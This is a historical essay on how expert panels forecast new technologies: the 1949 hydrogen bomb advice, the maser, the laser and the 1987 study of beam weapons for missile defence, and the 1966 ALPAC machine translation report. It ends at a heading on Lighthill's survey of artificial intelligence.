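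The estimate changed again on its way to the President. Lilienthal (1949), in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*, forwarded a memorandum from all five commissioners. They wrote that the Super had a better than even chance of working and would probably take at least three years. They left out the five-year limit and the condition that the effort be concerted, but they attached the committee's advice.

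The commissioners also listed their technical premises separately from more general considerations, and called the premises "technical and demonstrable". One was that the Russians could probably develop a Super about as quickly as the Americans, which nobody could demonstrate. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, had told his staff in October that the Americans knew almost nothing about the Soviet programme, so the laboratory should stop assuming any timetable for it.

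### Why the advisers said no

All eight members present agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment. They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon.

Six members of the General Advisory Committee, led by Conant, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to never producing the hydrogen bomb. They argued that it differed in kind from the atomic bomb, because its power had no inherent limit and using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians. It might become "a weapon of genocide". They feared the radioactivity from even a few explosions, and expected the weapon to turn world opinion against the United States. If the Russians used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They saw refusing to build it as a chance to set some limit on total war by example.

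Fermi and Rabi used even stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the President to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors. The Super was hard to investigate without a test, so a country would have to test one before relying on it, and other countries would very probably detect the test.

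Galison and Bernstein find serious gaps in both statements. Fermi and Rabi implied that America would need the Super if the Russians built one, but also wrote that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. The majority did not challenge them. No one explained why the committee, which had supported slow work on the Super since 1947, now wanted none. Oppenheimer had written on 21 October that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He later credited Conant with changing his mind.

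### The case for the weapon

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb rarely disputed the odds that it would work. Karl Compton, the former president of MIT, told Truman that it was foolish to forgo the weapon when nobody could inspect the Soviet Union. Strauss doubted that "a government of atheists" would give it up on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the Super if the United States did not. They estimated that finding out whether it worked would cost $100 million to $200 million.

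Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the moral distinction, asking why it was worse to devastate 1,000 square miles with one Super than with 143 atomic bombs. DuBridge replied that the country should try to improve its moral position even if that position was already bad. He also doubted that the Super would save much. About thirty atomic bombs could do the same damage to any realistic target, and one Super would use resources that could make eight. After other costs, the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same money.

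Teller had an argument for pursuing the Super that did not depend on optimism about its feasibility. He wrote to his colleagues that the country must either build it as soon as possible or "be able to say with reasonable confidence that the Super is not feasible". This is usually a good argument for an inquiry, but the only conclusive inquiry here was to build and explode the bomb, and the majority thought mankind would be better off without that demonstration.

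The two sides disagreed about whether success would be a gain or a loss, so a more accurate forecast would not have settled the dispute. If both had put the chance of success at 90 per cent, supporters would have worried more about a Soviet Super, and Conant more about an American one.

Three of the five commissioners opposed the weapon. One of them, Henry Smyth, had written the official history of the atomic bomb. He admitted he doubted that anyone could predict events, and argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer and, an associate recalled, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example".

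On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. Acheson had wanted to say explicitly that the government would investigate first and decide on production later, but Johnson objected. On 10 March, after learning that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, although nobody yet knew whether the bomb would work.

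### A different route

The approach physicists were considering in 1949 soon looked unpromising. During 1950, calculations by Fermi and Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, suggested it would fail. By September most of the advisory committee doubted that the Super would work soon, or at all. Teller challenged the calculations that autumn but had no new idea. Estimates of how many atomic bombs would have to be given up for each hydrogen bomb also rose. DuBridge had estimated eight, but in November Gordon Dean, by then the Commission's chairman, told Congress it might be a hundred or more. Around the end of the year, a ten-man panel under Oppenheimer concluded that a hydrogen bomb was unlikely within five years.

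In March 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed a different idea that removed many of the technical obstacles. The advisory committee soon thought it might lead to a test within about a year. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a device in the Pacific that released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) puts this at roughly 1,000 times the yield of the first atomic bombs, as physicists had predicted since the early 1940s. The device was the size of a house, too large to use as a weapon. A bomb that an aircraft could carry followed in March 1954, within the committee's five-year estimate.

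### Credit for the forecast

The 1949 committee deserves some credit for estimating the odds that the problem would be solved while refusing to estimate the odds that a particular design would work. Its forecast allowed for a solution that nobody had yet imagined. The 1946 conference also said that a Super would probably work, but it was right by luck, since its main reason was that the design it was considering would work with simple changes, which was wrong. Buckingham had made the opposite mistake about the jet engine. He correctly rejected the design he had assumed, but then dismissed other designs too.

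Still, the committee's later pessimism suggests that its odds depended more on the old design than its wording implied. In the example of five independent approaches, ruling out one lowers the chance of success only from 56 per cent to 48. The advisers' confidence fell much further when the approach they were considering failed in 1950. The comparison is rough, because the committee had three new members by then and Oppenheimer's panel was a different group. Although the panel knew much more about the Super than the committee had in 1949, its forecast was less accurate, because nearly all the new knowledge concerned a design that turned out not to matter.

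The five-year limit is harder to judge. Bethe argued in 1952 that the new idea had come from a series of accidents, and that nobody could have predicted when it would come. If he was right, the committee was lucky with its date. Teller thought the idea had grown naturally out of earlier work and would have come years sooner with more effort. Galison and Bernstein point out that Teller's opponents praised his genius to defend the slow pace at Los Alamos, while Teller played it down to criticise that pace.

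The Soviet Union tested a similar bomb in November 1955, which suggests that other good physicists could have found the idea. The Soviet test is only weak support for Teller, since the Soviet scientists knew from the American test that some such design existed. A forecaster can reasonably expect a large group of able people to find a solution without knowing what it will be, but the five-year estimate was probably little better than a guess. One success also can't show whether "better than even" was the right figure, since it is consistent with both a 51 per cent chance and a 95 per cent chance.

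### Did moral objections colour the estimate?

Supporters of the weapon accused the advisers of exaggerating its technical difficulties because they did not want it to exist. York rejects this charge for 1949, noting that the committee told the Commission the bomb would probably work. Given what anyone then knew, he writes, that statement "could hardly have been more positive". Members who wanted to use physics as an excuse would have been unlikely to make it. The committee also supported a smaller experiment, already planned for 1951, to investigate the same kind of nuclear reaction.

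Few people could check this at the time, because the report stayed secret until the government released almost all of it in 1974. In 1954, the Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the Super was a central issue.

The accusation is more plausible for the winter of 1950 to 1951. Strauss complained that men who had first objected on moral grounds were now raising scientific objections. He compared relying on them to giving a campaign to "a commander who did not want to fight". Ulam remembered that Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad to learn of the difficulties", and Bethe hoped the bomb would prove impossible.

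But the technical difficulties were real. Ulam had no moral doubts about the work, and Teller could not refute the calculations. Oppenheimer's panel included Alvarez and three generals who usually supported the Super, although Alvarez later claimed that Oppenheimer had duped him. The best evidence that Oppenheimer was not inventing technical objections is that, by Teller's own account, he "warmly supported" the new idea in 1951 instead of looking for another objection.

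Moral objections may have influenced how the panel used its forecast more than the forecast itself. The panel used the long timetable as a reason to put Los Alamos's resources into atomic bombs, and if the laboratory had fully followed that advice, the hydrogen bomb would probably have taken longer. Supporters had similar biases. In 1947 Fermi said that the work needed a theorist as able as Teller but with "a high degree of pessimism" about the Super, presumably because he did not trust an enthusiast to judge it.

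### York's assessment

York was a well-informed judge but not a neutral one. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he recalled that he was director of the new Livermore weapons laboratory, where Teller also worked, when the first hydrogen device exploded. By the 1970s he had become a critic of the arms race. Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes his view that American policy had driven the race substantially faster than national security required.

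In 1975 Herbert York asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the General Advisory Committee's 1949 advice against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The Americans, alarmed by a smaller Soviet test in 1953 and helped by better computers, test theirs between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have made little difference, since it takes years to turn a prototype into an arsenal. In his most probable case, the Soviet test comes after the American one, in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists lack the example of the 1952 American explosion. York called the belief that following the committee's advice would have led to disaster "almost surely wrong".

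York's dates are conjecture, but his argument that the risk was small is persuasive. He knew in 1975 that the Soviet programme had been behind. In 1949 Alvarez and Ernest Lawrence feared that it was ahead, and nobody could prove them wrong. The majority's best argument did not depend on which country was ahead, because they believed that America's atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation even if the Russians built a Super first. York agreed, and noted that the United States also had a very powerful atomic bomb by November 1952.

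York thought restraint might have delayed the hydrogen bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could negotiate a ban, but he put the chance of that at much less than even. According to Alvarez, Oppenheimer predicted over lunch during the October meeting that the Soviet Union would not build the weapon if America didn't. York found that both countries had started high-priority programmes at about the same time, which makes the prediction doubtful. The majority did not include this prediction in their statement.

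## Lasers and beam weapons, 1951 to 1987

In April 1987 the American Physical Society, the country's largest organisation of physicists, published a study of whether lasers and particle beams could defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Its panel concluded that nobody yet knew enough to say, and that finding out would take at least ten years of intensive research. Herbert York and Charles Townes helped review the study before publication. In the 1950s, eminent colleagues had told Townes that the forerunner of the laser could not work. Over the following decades, defence officials overestimated lasers and spent heavily on laser weapons that never entered service.

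A laser produces a narrow, intense beam of light of almost a single wavelength. Atoms can store energy and release it as light, and passing light of the right wavelength triggers the release. Normally most atoms are in their lowest energy state and absorb light. If an energy source puts more atoms into a higher state than remain in a lower one, the light gains more energy than it loses. Mirrors at each end of the material send the light back and forth through it, strengthening the light, and one mirror lets a little out as the beam. A maser does the same with microwaves, the short radio waves that radar uses.

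According to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, the principle behind the laser goes back to Einstein in 1916, and scientists had the theory and the optical techniques to build one in the 1930s. Nobody proposed a laser in those years, so no panel rejected it. In *The first laser*, Townes asked what other important phenomena "we are blindly missing today".

### The doubts about the maser

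Townes thought of the maser in 1951, while he was a professor at Columbia University. The Office of Naval Research had asked him and other physicists to find a way to make powerful beams at ever shorter wavelengths. They surveyed the whole field and found nothing promising. On the morning of their last meeting in Washington, Townes sat in a park wondering why every method had failed, and thought of using molecules. He later said the idea had in a sense come "out of the committee", because the survey convinced him that only something drastic would work.

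Several famous physicists told Charles Townes that the maser would not work. They were giving their own opinions in conversation, and nobody had asked them for a judgement as a panel. Historydraft's *Charles H. Townes, Nikolay Basov, and Aleksandr Prokhorov shared the Nobel Prize* reports that Niels Bohr, John von Neumann and Llewellyn Thomas thought the maser was impossible because it would violate Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and that I. I. Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, both at Columbia, expected it to be impractical and not worth the effort.

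Critics argued that the maser could not produce the precise frequency Townes promised, because each molecule crosses it in a small fraction of a second and the uncertainty principle implies that a short signal cannot have a precise frequency. This is correct for a single molecule, but the maser's signal comes from a great many molecules together. The wave already inside the maser keeps them in step, so the signal lasts far longer than any one molecule takes to cross.

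IEEE Spectrum's *Maser Man Charles Townes Dead At 99* recounts that after Townes had worked on the maser for two and a half years, the past and present chairmen of the physics department came to his office, told him that all three knew it would not work, and asked him to stop wasting money. He refused, and because he had tenure, they could not easily overrule him. The maser worked three months later, in the spring of 1954.

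The maser work had occupied one graduate student and one postdoctoral researcher, in a laboratory that the armed services already supported. As with the jet engine, a small team could build a convincing test for very little money, and a working device answered both the theoretical objection and the practical one. It did not persuade everyone at once. *Charles Townes*, a biographical web page, reports that Bohr still insisted the maser could not work after Townes had demonstrated it.

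Nearly all these stories come from Townes, who had little reason to remember the colleagues who encouraged him. They also don't show how often the physicists who discouraged him were right when they told others to stop.

### From the maser to the laser

Most physicists, extrapolating from one design of maser, expected masers to become harder to build as the wavelength shortened. Excited atoms lose their energy faster at short wavelengths, so the power needed might be too great. A maser's cavity was also about as long as its wave, and nobody could make one small enough for light. Bromberg (1988), in *The Birth of the Laser*, describes how Townes went through the equations in 1957 and found that visible light needed no more excited atoms than longer waves did. His brother-in-law Arthur Schawlow, of Bell Laboratories, replaced the tiny cavity with a long one with mirrors at its ends.

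Schawlow then made a similar mistake when he said publicly that the most common kind of ruby would not work in a laser the way Theodore Maiman, of the Hughes Research Laboratories in California, later used it. A measurement at Westinghouse seemed to support him by suggesting that ruby used only about 1 per cent of the light it absorbed. Maiman distrusted the figure, measured the efficiency himself and found it high. His supervisor doubted that ruby was promising, but Hughes let him continue with company money, and Maiman operated the first laser on 16 May 1960.

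*Physical Review Letters* turned down Maiman's report. Some physicists were sceptical because he had not seen a bright beam. He had, however, measured a narrowing of the light's range of frequencies, which Townes considered definite proof. The sceptics were too literal in expecting a beam, since the theory had predicted the narrowing and Maiman's apparatus was not set up to show a beam.

### The money for Gould and the hope of a death ray

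Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia, had written down his own plan for a laser in November 1957. He saw sooner than Townes and Schawlow that a laser might concentrate enormous power. His employer, a small research company, TRG, took the plan to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the government had created in 1958 to support risky military research. ARPA's director had already told Congress that the agency's work "might lead to a death ray".

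Hecht reports in *Half a Century of Laser Weapons* that a review panel saw good prospects for using lasers to communicate, mark targets and measure distances. The panel thought these uses justified the $300,000 TRG had requested. Paul Adams, who managed the agency's optics projects, was so enthusiastic that he arranged a contract for $999,000. Gould later said of the officers he met that "they were just too eager to believe".

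The panel had judged well, since all three uses became important. Adams tripled the budget partly because the agency was also interested in beam weapons, and Bromberg adds that the agency had more money than it could easily spend. The Pentagon then classified the project and refused Gould a security clearance because of his youthful connection with Marxism, so he could not work on his own idea. Maiman built the first working laser using company funds.

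His success made the military much more ambitious. *How the Military Responded to the Laser* (Seidel, 1988) quotes a 1962 letter from Major General August Schomburg, who ran the Army's missile command and thought the laser might be "the biggest breakthrough in the weapons area since the atomic bomb". That March the head of the Air Force, General Curtis LeMay, predicted that beam weapons would bring about the "technological disarmament of nuclear weapons". The Air Force budgeted $27 million for a five-year project on lasers that could attack satellites. Hecht writes that many physicists were sceptical but hesitated to oppose the Pentagon.

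Some official advice was more careful. In 1961 ARPA asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that worked for the Pentagon, to review radiation weapons. William Culver, the institute's optics specialist, put the chance of a useful laser weapon at much less than even, but recommended that leading experts examine the question. The experts he had in mind included Townes and Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard. They met at the end of the year and recommended a high-priority research project.

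This advice was reasonable even if the odds of success were low, but the project's managers set out to build a large model within 18 months, which was closer to development than to a limited test. One Pentagon official had warned that the subject might become a "glamour wagon" for questionable programmes.

By 1965 ARPA had cut back its work on solid lasers for weapons, because heat shattered the glass and ruby rods when engineers pushed them to higher energies. That August a panel advising the Air Force's research and development command met at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, and its conclusions appeared as the National Research Council's *Report of the Optical Masers Panel of the Advisory Committee to AFSC* (1965). "Optical maser" was then a common name for the laser. Later histories have paid the report little attention. Hecht's account does not mention it and attributes ARPA's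 cutback to the broken rods, so the panel probably had less influence on the programme than the rod failures did.

The cutback did not last, because gas lasers could carry away their heat and soon reached much higher powers. Each armed service wanted its own laser. In one Air Force trial, the beam locked onto a weather tower and melted it. By 1980 research on high-energy lasers had cost about $1.5 billion, and the United States had no laser weapon in service. An airborne laser shot down a missile in 1983, but critics called it a ten-ton watch because it was so large and complicated.

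### The uses that advisers missed

Low-energy lasers had cost the military about the same amount and had given it useful equipment. Laser-guided bombs reached Vietnam less than a decade after Maiman's experiment, and by the mid-1970s American soldiers had hand-held laser rangefinders. Both were close to the modest uses that ARPA's review panel had endorsed in 1959.

Civilian uses grew much larger, and nobody had foreseen some of the most common ones. Townes recalled that people used to tell him, partly as a joke, that the laser was "a solution looking for a problem". Semiconductor lasers, first operated in 1962 and now the most common type, are used in supermarket bar-code scanners, fibre-optic telephone lines and laser pointers. Surgeons use other types to operate on eyes. Townes said in the Academy of Achievement's *Charles H. Townes, Ph.D* that even with the maser, he had recognised some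 practical applications immediately but had "no inkling" of many others.

Forecasters did better with broad fields than with products. Gould's 1957 notebook included communications, radar and chemistry among the laser's possible uses. In November 1964, *Applications of Lasers* (Stickley 1964), a survey for an Air Force laboratory, grouped laser applications under precision measurement, communications, biology and medicine, other sciences, metalworking and miscellaneous. That list has held up far better than Schomburg's letter. But a product such as a bar-code reader also depends on cheap computers and on shops agreeing to print codes on their goods, and laser experts had no special knowledge of either.

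Officials understandably overrated the weapon, because they could easily imagine its value and it addressed a danger they already worried about. The laser's use in supermarkets addressed no such danger, and no Pentagon office was responsible for it.

### The Physical Society's study

Interest in defensive lasers revived at the end of the 1970s. An engineer at Lockheed proposed 18 orbiting battle stations, and in 1979 a senator claimed that the country could build the system for $10 billion. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to develop a defence that could destroy nuclear missiles before they reached the United States. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was spending about $1 billion a year on optics by the mid-1980s.

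Physicists disagreed sharply about whether it could work, so the American Physical Society set up its own panel, which produced *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, by Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues. "Directed energy" covers lasers and beams of fast particles. Bloembergen, by then a Nobel laureate, co-chaired the panel with Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, whose 1965 carbon dioxide laser the military had scaled up. Of the 16 members, Petras Avizonis came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, two others from the Sandia weapons laboratory, one from the US Military Academy, and most of the rest from universities. York, Townes and Schawlow sat on a separate six-member review committee.

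Two private foundations gave $200,000 each and the society paid the rest, although the President's science adviser had offered to seek federal money. The government still gave the panel classified briefings. It then spent nearly seven months checking the text for secrets and removed some details of how an enemy might defeat the defence. The head of the review committee, George Pake, wrote that no existing secret information would invalidate the basic conclusions. That assurance depended on access to classified information, so readers outside the government could not check it.

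The panel concentrated on how to destroy missiles during the few minutes when their engines are burning, and how to tell real warheads from decoys later. It left out cost, arms control, software, battle management, and weapons that would destroy a missile by hitting it.

For each technology, the panel worked out what performance the task would require and compared it with the best that anyone had demonstrated. It generally gave the gap in powers of ten.

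| Technology | Improvement needed, as published in April 1987 |
|---|---|
| Most powerful chemical lasers | At least 100 times in power |
| Atomic iodine lasers | At least 100,000 times in power |
| Excimer lasers, which emit short pulses | At least 10,000 times in energy per pulse |
| Free-electron lasers | Several physical ideas still to be tested |
| X-ray lasers | Many physical ideas still to be tested |
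| Neutral particle beams | 100 times in voltage and in the share of time the beam is on |
| Electron beams | At least 10 times in voltage, 100 in pulse length and 1,000 in average power |

Supporting equipment also fell short. Systems for correcting a beam's distortion needed at least 100 times as many adjustable parts as anyone had demonstrated, and had to handle far more power. In *APS*, a set of extracts from the study, The Scientist's editors summarised the gaps as factors of 100 to a million or more.

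This method is much more useful than a simple yes or no, because an official can see which part is furthest behind and update the figure when somebody builds a better laser. It also shows how much experts disagree. If a laser's power doubles every two years, a gap of 20 times takes about 9 years to close, a gap of 100 times about 13, and a gap of 10,000 times about 27. Two experts whose estimates of the gap differ fivefold are therefore less than five years apart on the date.

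The panel stressed that the improvements had to fit together, since a laser that gains power but loses focus may be no better as a weapon. One member, Richard Zare, compared the problem to scaling up a car by a factor of a thousand, where it is unclear whether to increase the weight, the size or the speed. The required performance could also rise, because the Soviet Union would have years to toughen its missiles or prepare to attack the defensive satellites. Even a laser too weak to stop missiles might damage those satellites.

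Bloembergen and colleagues concluded that there was too little information to decide whether anyone could close the gaps. They estimated that "even in the best of circumstances" an informed decision would require a decade or more of intensive research. A working defence would need further development after that. They did not expect a substantial beam weapon in any missile defence before 2000. They also warned that engineering an immature technology too early would freeze it at an inadequate level and take money from better ideas.

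The panel never called the weapons impossible. Patel told reporters that the panel had not said whether the system would work because "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means". Buckingham had also lacked a specific design when he assessed the jet engine, so he assumed one.

### The critics and the authors' replies

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the government's missile defence office, set out its objections to the study in *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987). It praised the technical chapters and planned to use them as a benchmark for measuring progress, but it called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It argued that recent progress had made the study out of date, citing a free-electron laser that now produced visible light and a particle source that now ran continuously.

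The office's best criticism was that no analysis in the report supported the ten-year estimate or any other timetable. Avizonis, a member of the panel, agreed. He told the *Albuquerque Tribune* that ten years was "a tremendous overgeneralization" and that the panel had not examined the question in great detail. He thought the important finding was that no basic science ruled the weapons out. The summary presented the ten-year estimate, which was an experienced guess, with similar authority to the gaps, which rested on measurements and calculations.

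In practice, the two sides nevertheless disagreed little about timing. The missile defence office wanted to be ready to decide on full-scale development in the 1990s, and the study's decade-long timescales, counted from 1987, ran to 1997. Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, the study's most detailed critics, told members of Congress that these timescales came as "no surprise" to people in the field.

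Wood and Canavan alleged that the numbers were wrong by factors of 10 to 100 or more, and that every error made missile defence look harder than it was. They suggested that the members had expected it to be nearly impossible and so had not checked results that agreed with them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society, compared its publication standards with the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis. The critics had expectations of their own, since Seitz chaired the missile defence programme's scientific advisory committee and Wood and Canavan worked on the weapons.

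*Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) sets out ten disputed points with replies. Canavan was right about the power of chemical lasers. The study's summary gave the best achieved power as a little over 200 kilowatts, while the body of the report gave more than a megawatt. Bloembergen and Patel blamed a clerical error, made when the secrecy rules changed during the long security review, and revised the shortfall in power from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20. They added that the record-holding laser could not be made much larger, so progress would have to start again from another design.

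Canavan also argued that existing chemical lasers were within a factor of 3 of being useful. He was considering many small lasers in low orbits, firing at the missiles the Soviet Union already had. Bloembergen and Patel considered the tougher missiles the Soviet Union might have by the time the defence was ready, and they thought satellites in low orbits would be too easy to destroy. Because the tasks were different, factors of 3 and 20 could both be roughly correct.

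The same was true of the largest alleged errors. Canavan thought the study had overstated the power of free-electron lasers by 50 to 100 times, but his figures were for lasers in space. The study had assumed a laser on the ground, with its beam passing up through the air and along a chain of orbiting mirrors. The authors replied that Canavan's alternative of 50 or more small lasers on the ground would need the same total power, and that he had left out the mirrors to relay the beams. He also alleged a 160-fold error for excimer lasers. Most of that came from assuming that the beam would reach the missile in a much smaller spot, and the authors did not believe any system could focus so tightly over such a distance.

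The authors lowered their estimate of the electrical power needed for a particle beam from a gigawatt to a typical figure of 200 megawatts, within a range of 100 to 1,000. Wood and Canavan estimated 30 megawatts, which Canavan raised to about 80 when he used the authors' figure for the beam's energy. The authors also moved closer to the government's figure for a satellite's everyday power needs, but still thought the satellite would need a nuclear reactor, because large solar panels would be an easy target.

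Three of the remaining points concerned how the Soviet Union could respond. Canavan calculated that missiles with protective coatings could carry only 30 to 50 per cent of their usual warheads, while the authors said 60 to 70 per cent. They also disagreed about whether missiles could spin to spread the heat of a laser. They found that they hardly disagreed about missiles that burn their fuel very quickly. The last point, the distance between satellites and their targets, again depended on how low the satellites could safely orbit.

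If innocent mistakes were equally likely to make defence look harder or easier, five of them would all make it look harder about one time in 32. That gives some support to Wood and Canavan's suspicion. But they were looking for pessimistic errors and had no reason to publicise optimistic ones, and most of their examples were differences in assumptions rather than mistakes. Bloembergen and Patel observed that nobody disagreed about the basic physics or the equations, only about the values to put into them. They would have avoided much of the argument by printing a range of gaps for several designs and kinds of missile.

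The society's governing council made the dispute worse. The day after the study's release, it adopted a separate statement urging "no early commitment to the deployment of SDI components", which went well beyond the panel's subject. The missile defence office said several panel members had not been consulted. Wood and Canavan pointed out that nobody planned to use beam weapons in an early deployment, because the programme had shifted to weapons that collide with their targets. They were right that the study could not support advice about those weapons. The council had labelled its statement as separate, much as Oppenheimer's committee had done with its moral advice in 1949, but critics could now treat the technical report as part of a political campaign.

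### How the judgement has fared

No country had put a beam weapon into a national missile defence by 2000, or by 2026. Wood and Canavan had told Congress that the chances of an effective defence were quite reasonable "during the next decade and at moderate cost". They were not speaking only of beams, but that decade ended without an effective defence, so the panel's forecast of the timing was more accurate than theirs.

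It does not deserve full credit for this, because the Cold War ended and most of the large laser programmes gradually ended too. A ground test had reached about a megawatt in 1991. Nobody can know how far the programmes would have got if they had continued, and the estimate of "a decade or more" gave only an earliest date.

Later evidence fits the panel's view that the obstacles lay in basic knowledge as well as engineering. *The Promise and Problems of Laser Weapons*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports on a 2001 task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense. The task force wanted an additional $100 million to $150 million a year for basic laser research, and thought laser weapons were unlikely to fulfil their potential without that money.

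The Airborne Laser, a large chemical laser in a converted Boeing 747, came closest to testing the panel's judgement. Its task was much easier than the one Reagan had set, since it had to stop only a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, at distances of up to a few hundred kilometres. In February 2010 it destroyed two test missiles in flight, which the panel had never said a laser couldn't do. The results fell far short of what the military needed, and the government cancelled the programme.

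By 2026 several armed forces had fielded lasers against drones, rockets and small boats. These weapons show that lasers can be practical on a battlefield, which the society's panel had not denied. The panel was considering ranges of 1,000 kilometres or more. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers for Surface, Air, and Missile Defense* (2015) counts one or two nautical miles as short range for a ship's laser and about ten as extended range. At 1,000 kilometres, a beam that spreads at the same angle covers nearly 3,000 times the area it covers at ten nautical miles, and heats each part of the target correspondingly less. Hecht calls the newer lasers' task "vastly easier" than stopping a massive Soviet attack.

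Short-range lasers also do not prove the panel right about missile defence, since nobody has used them to attempt it. They do show a limit of its method, because its figures applied to what it called "existing candidates" and could not cover designs that nobody had yet put forward. The newer weapons mostly use electrically powered solid-state and fibre lasers, and one such laser fired at 100 kilowatts for five minutes in 2009. Neither type was among the leading candidates whose gaps the panel measured in 1987.

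## Machine translation and early artificial intelligence, 1964 to 1973

The physicists who assessed beam weapons in 1987 could only measure existing lasers. Reviewers in two earlier studies of computing were also limited to the technology of their time. In 1966 an American committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, published a survey by the mathematician James Lighthill that was just as discouraging about general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). Both reviews were mostly accurate about the programs of their day. Support for the research fell sharply afterwards. Computers later used different methods to do much of what the reviewers had thought out of reach.

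### The translation committee

The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation funded machine translation research for about ten years, largely to read Russian science, before asking the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, first met in April 1964. The other members who stayed until the work was finished were the psychologist John Carroll and Anthony Oettinger, both of Harvard; the linguist Eric Hamp of Chicago; David Hays of the RAND Corporation; and the computer scientist Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Oettinger and Hays had worked on machine translation.

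ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as a computer producing useful text without human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific writing by machine. In 1962, after eight years of work, a Georgetown University project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than human translations.

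The committee relied on a 1965 test of how well people read Russian papers in human translation, in raw output from the Air Force's computer, and in the same output after an editor corrected it. In physics, readers of the raw output were 21 per cent slower and 10 per cent less accurate than readers of human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing reduced these gaps to 11, 3 and 13 per cent respectively. In the earth sciences, editing barely improved comprehension, which was 25 per cent lower with raw output and 23 per cent lower with corrected output.

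The costs were no more encouraging. The cheapest supplier was the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to part-time translators.

| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 words | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 (Russian words) | Excludes overhead |
| Air Force computer, with human correction | $36 (Russian words) | Excludes overhead and the cost of the equipment |
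| Air Force contractors | $33 (Russian words) | Includes the contractor's overhead |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 (English words) | Includes overhead |

The last figure looks slightly too low beside the others, because a Russian text usually gets longer in English translation. If 1,000 Russian words became 1,300 English ones, the price would be about $21, still far below the computer's. Better software alone would not have closed the gap. Correction made up 31 per cent of the computer's cost, so even flawless output would have cost about $25. Assembling the final pages accounted for another 40 per cent.

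The committee also printed four different systems' translations of one article on space biology. Guinea pigs became "maritime piglets" in one version, and in another the cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics". A human translator avoids such mistakes by knowing what the article is about. Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, wrote that work on machine translation had reached a "semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand what it was translating. The translations in a famous 1954 demonstration had read much better than these samples, but only because the sentences were simple or specially selected.

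ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It thought a sudden success was very unlikely, though nobody could rule it out. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would someday become feasible and economical, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the knowledge it required. The committee saw no reason to hurry, since the Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month.

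It recommended spending instead on the study of language with computers and on practical help for human translators. Officials were to support the first as a science, without expecting better translations from it. A German military agency already provided the second kind of help by having a computer print a glossary of the technical terms in each text. Translators without the glossary took 66 per cent longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors.

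Pierce later estimated that computational linguistics research deserved $2.5 million to $3 million a year. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over the previous decade, or $2 million a year, so he clearly wanted the research to continue. But some of the Academy's reviewers feared that officials who read the report in isolation would cut funding for linguistics along with machine translation.

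### How the translation verdict has aged

ALPAC was right about the systems it tested, and right that no foreseeable development would make them good enough. As of 2026, machine translation is routine even by ALPAC's strict definition. General-purpose AI models and free online services translate a Russian scientific paper into fluent English in seconds, and people mostly reserve human translators for work in which a mistake would have serious consequences or style matters.

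These systems learn from enormous collections of text, without anyone writing out the grammar for them. ALPAC had expected progress to come from a deeper understanding of language, so it backed a different route from the one that worked. Pierce came close in one respect when he warned that small experiments had been "seriously deceptive" and that researchers would meet the real problems only above a certain size of grammar, dictionary and collection of texts.

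The committee's larger mistake was to judge demand by how much translation people wanted at the prices human translators charged. It knew that one subsidised programme had requests for five times as much translation as it could supply, but dismissed this, arguing that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. The later market for machine translation fit that description. Hutchins's *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* describes later systems for email and web pages, most of which nobody would have paid a person to translate. Even in the 1960s, many recipients put up with poor machine translations because they wanted the information quickly.

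### One man's survey of artificial intelligence

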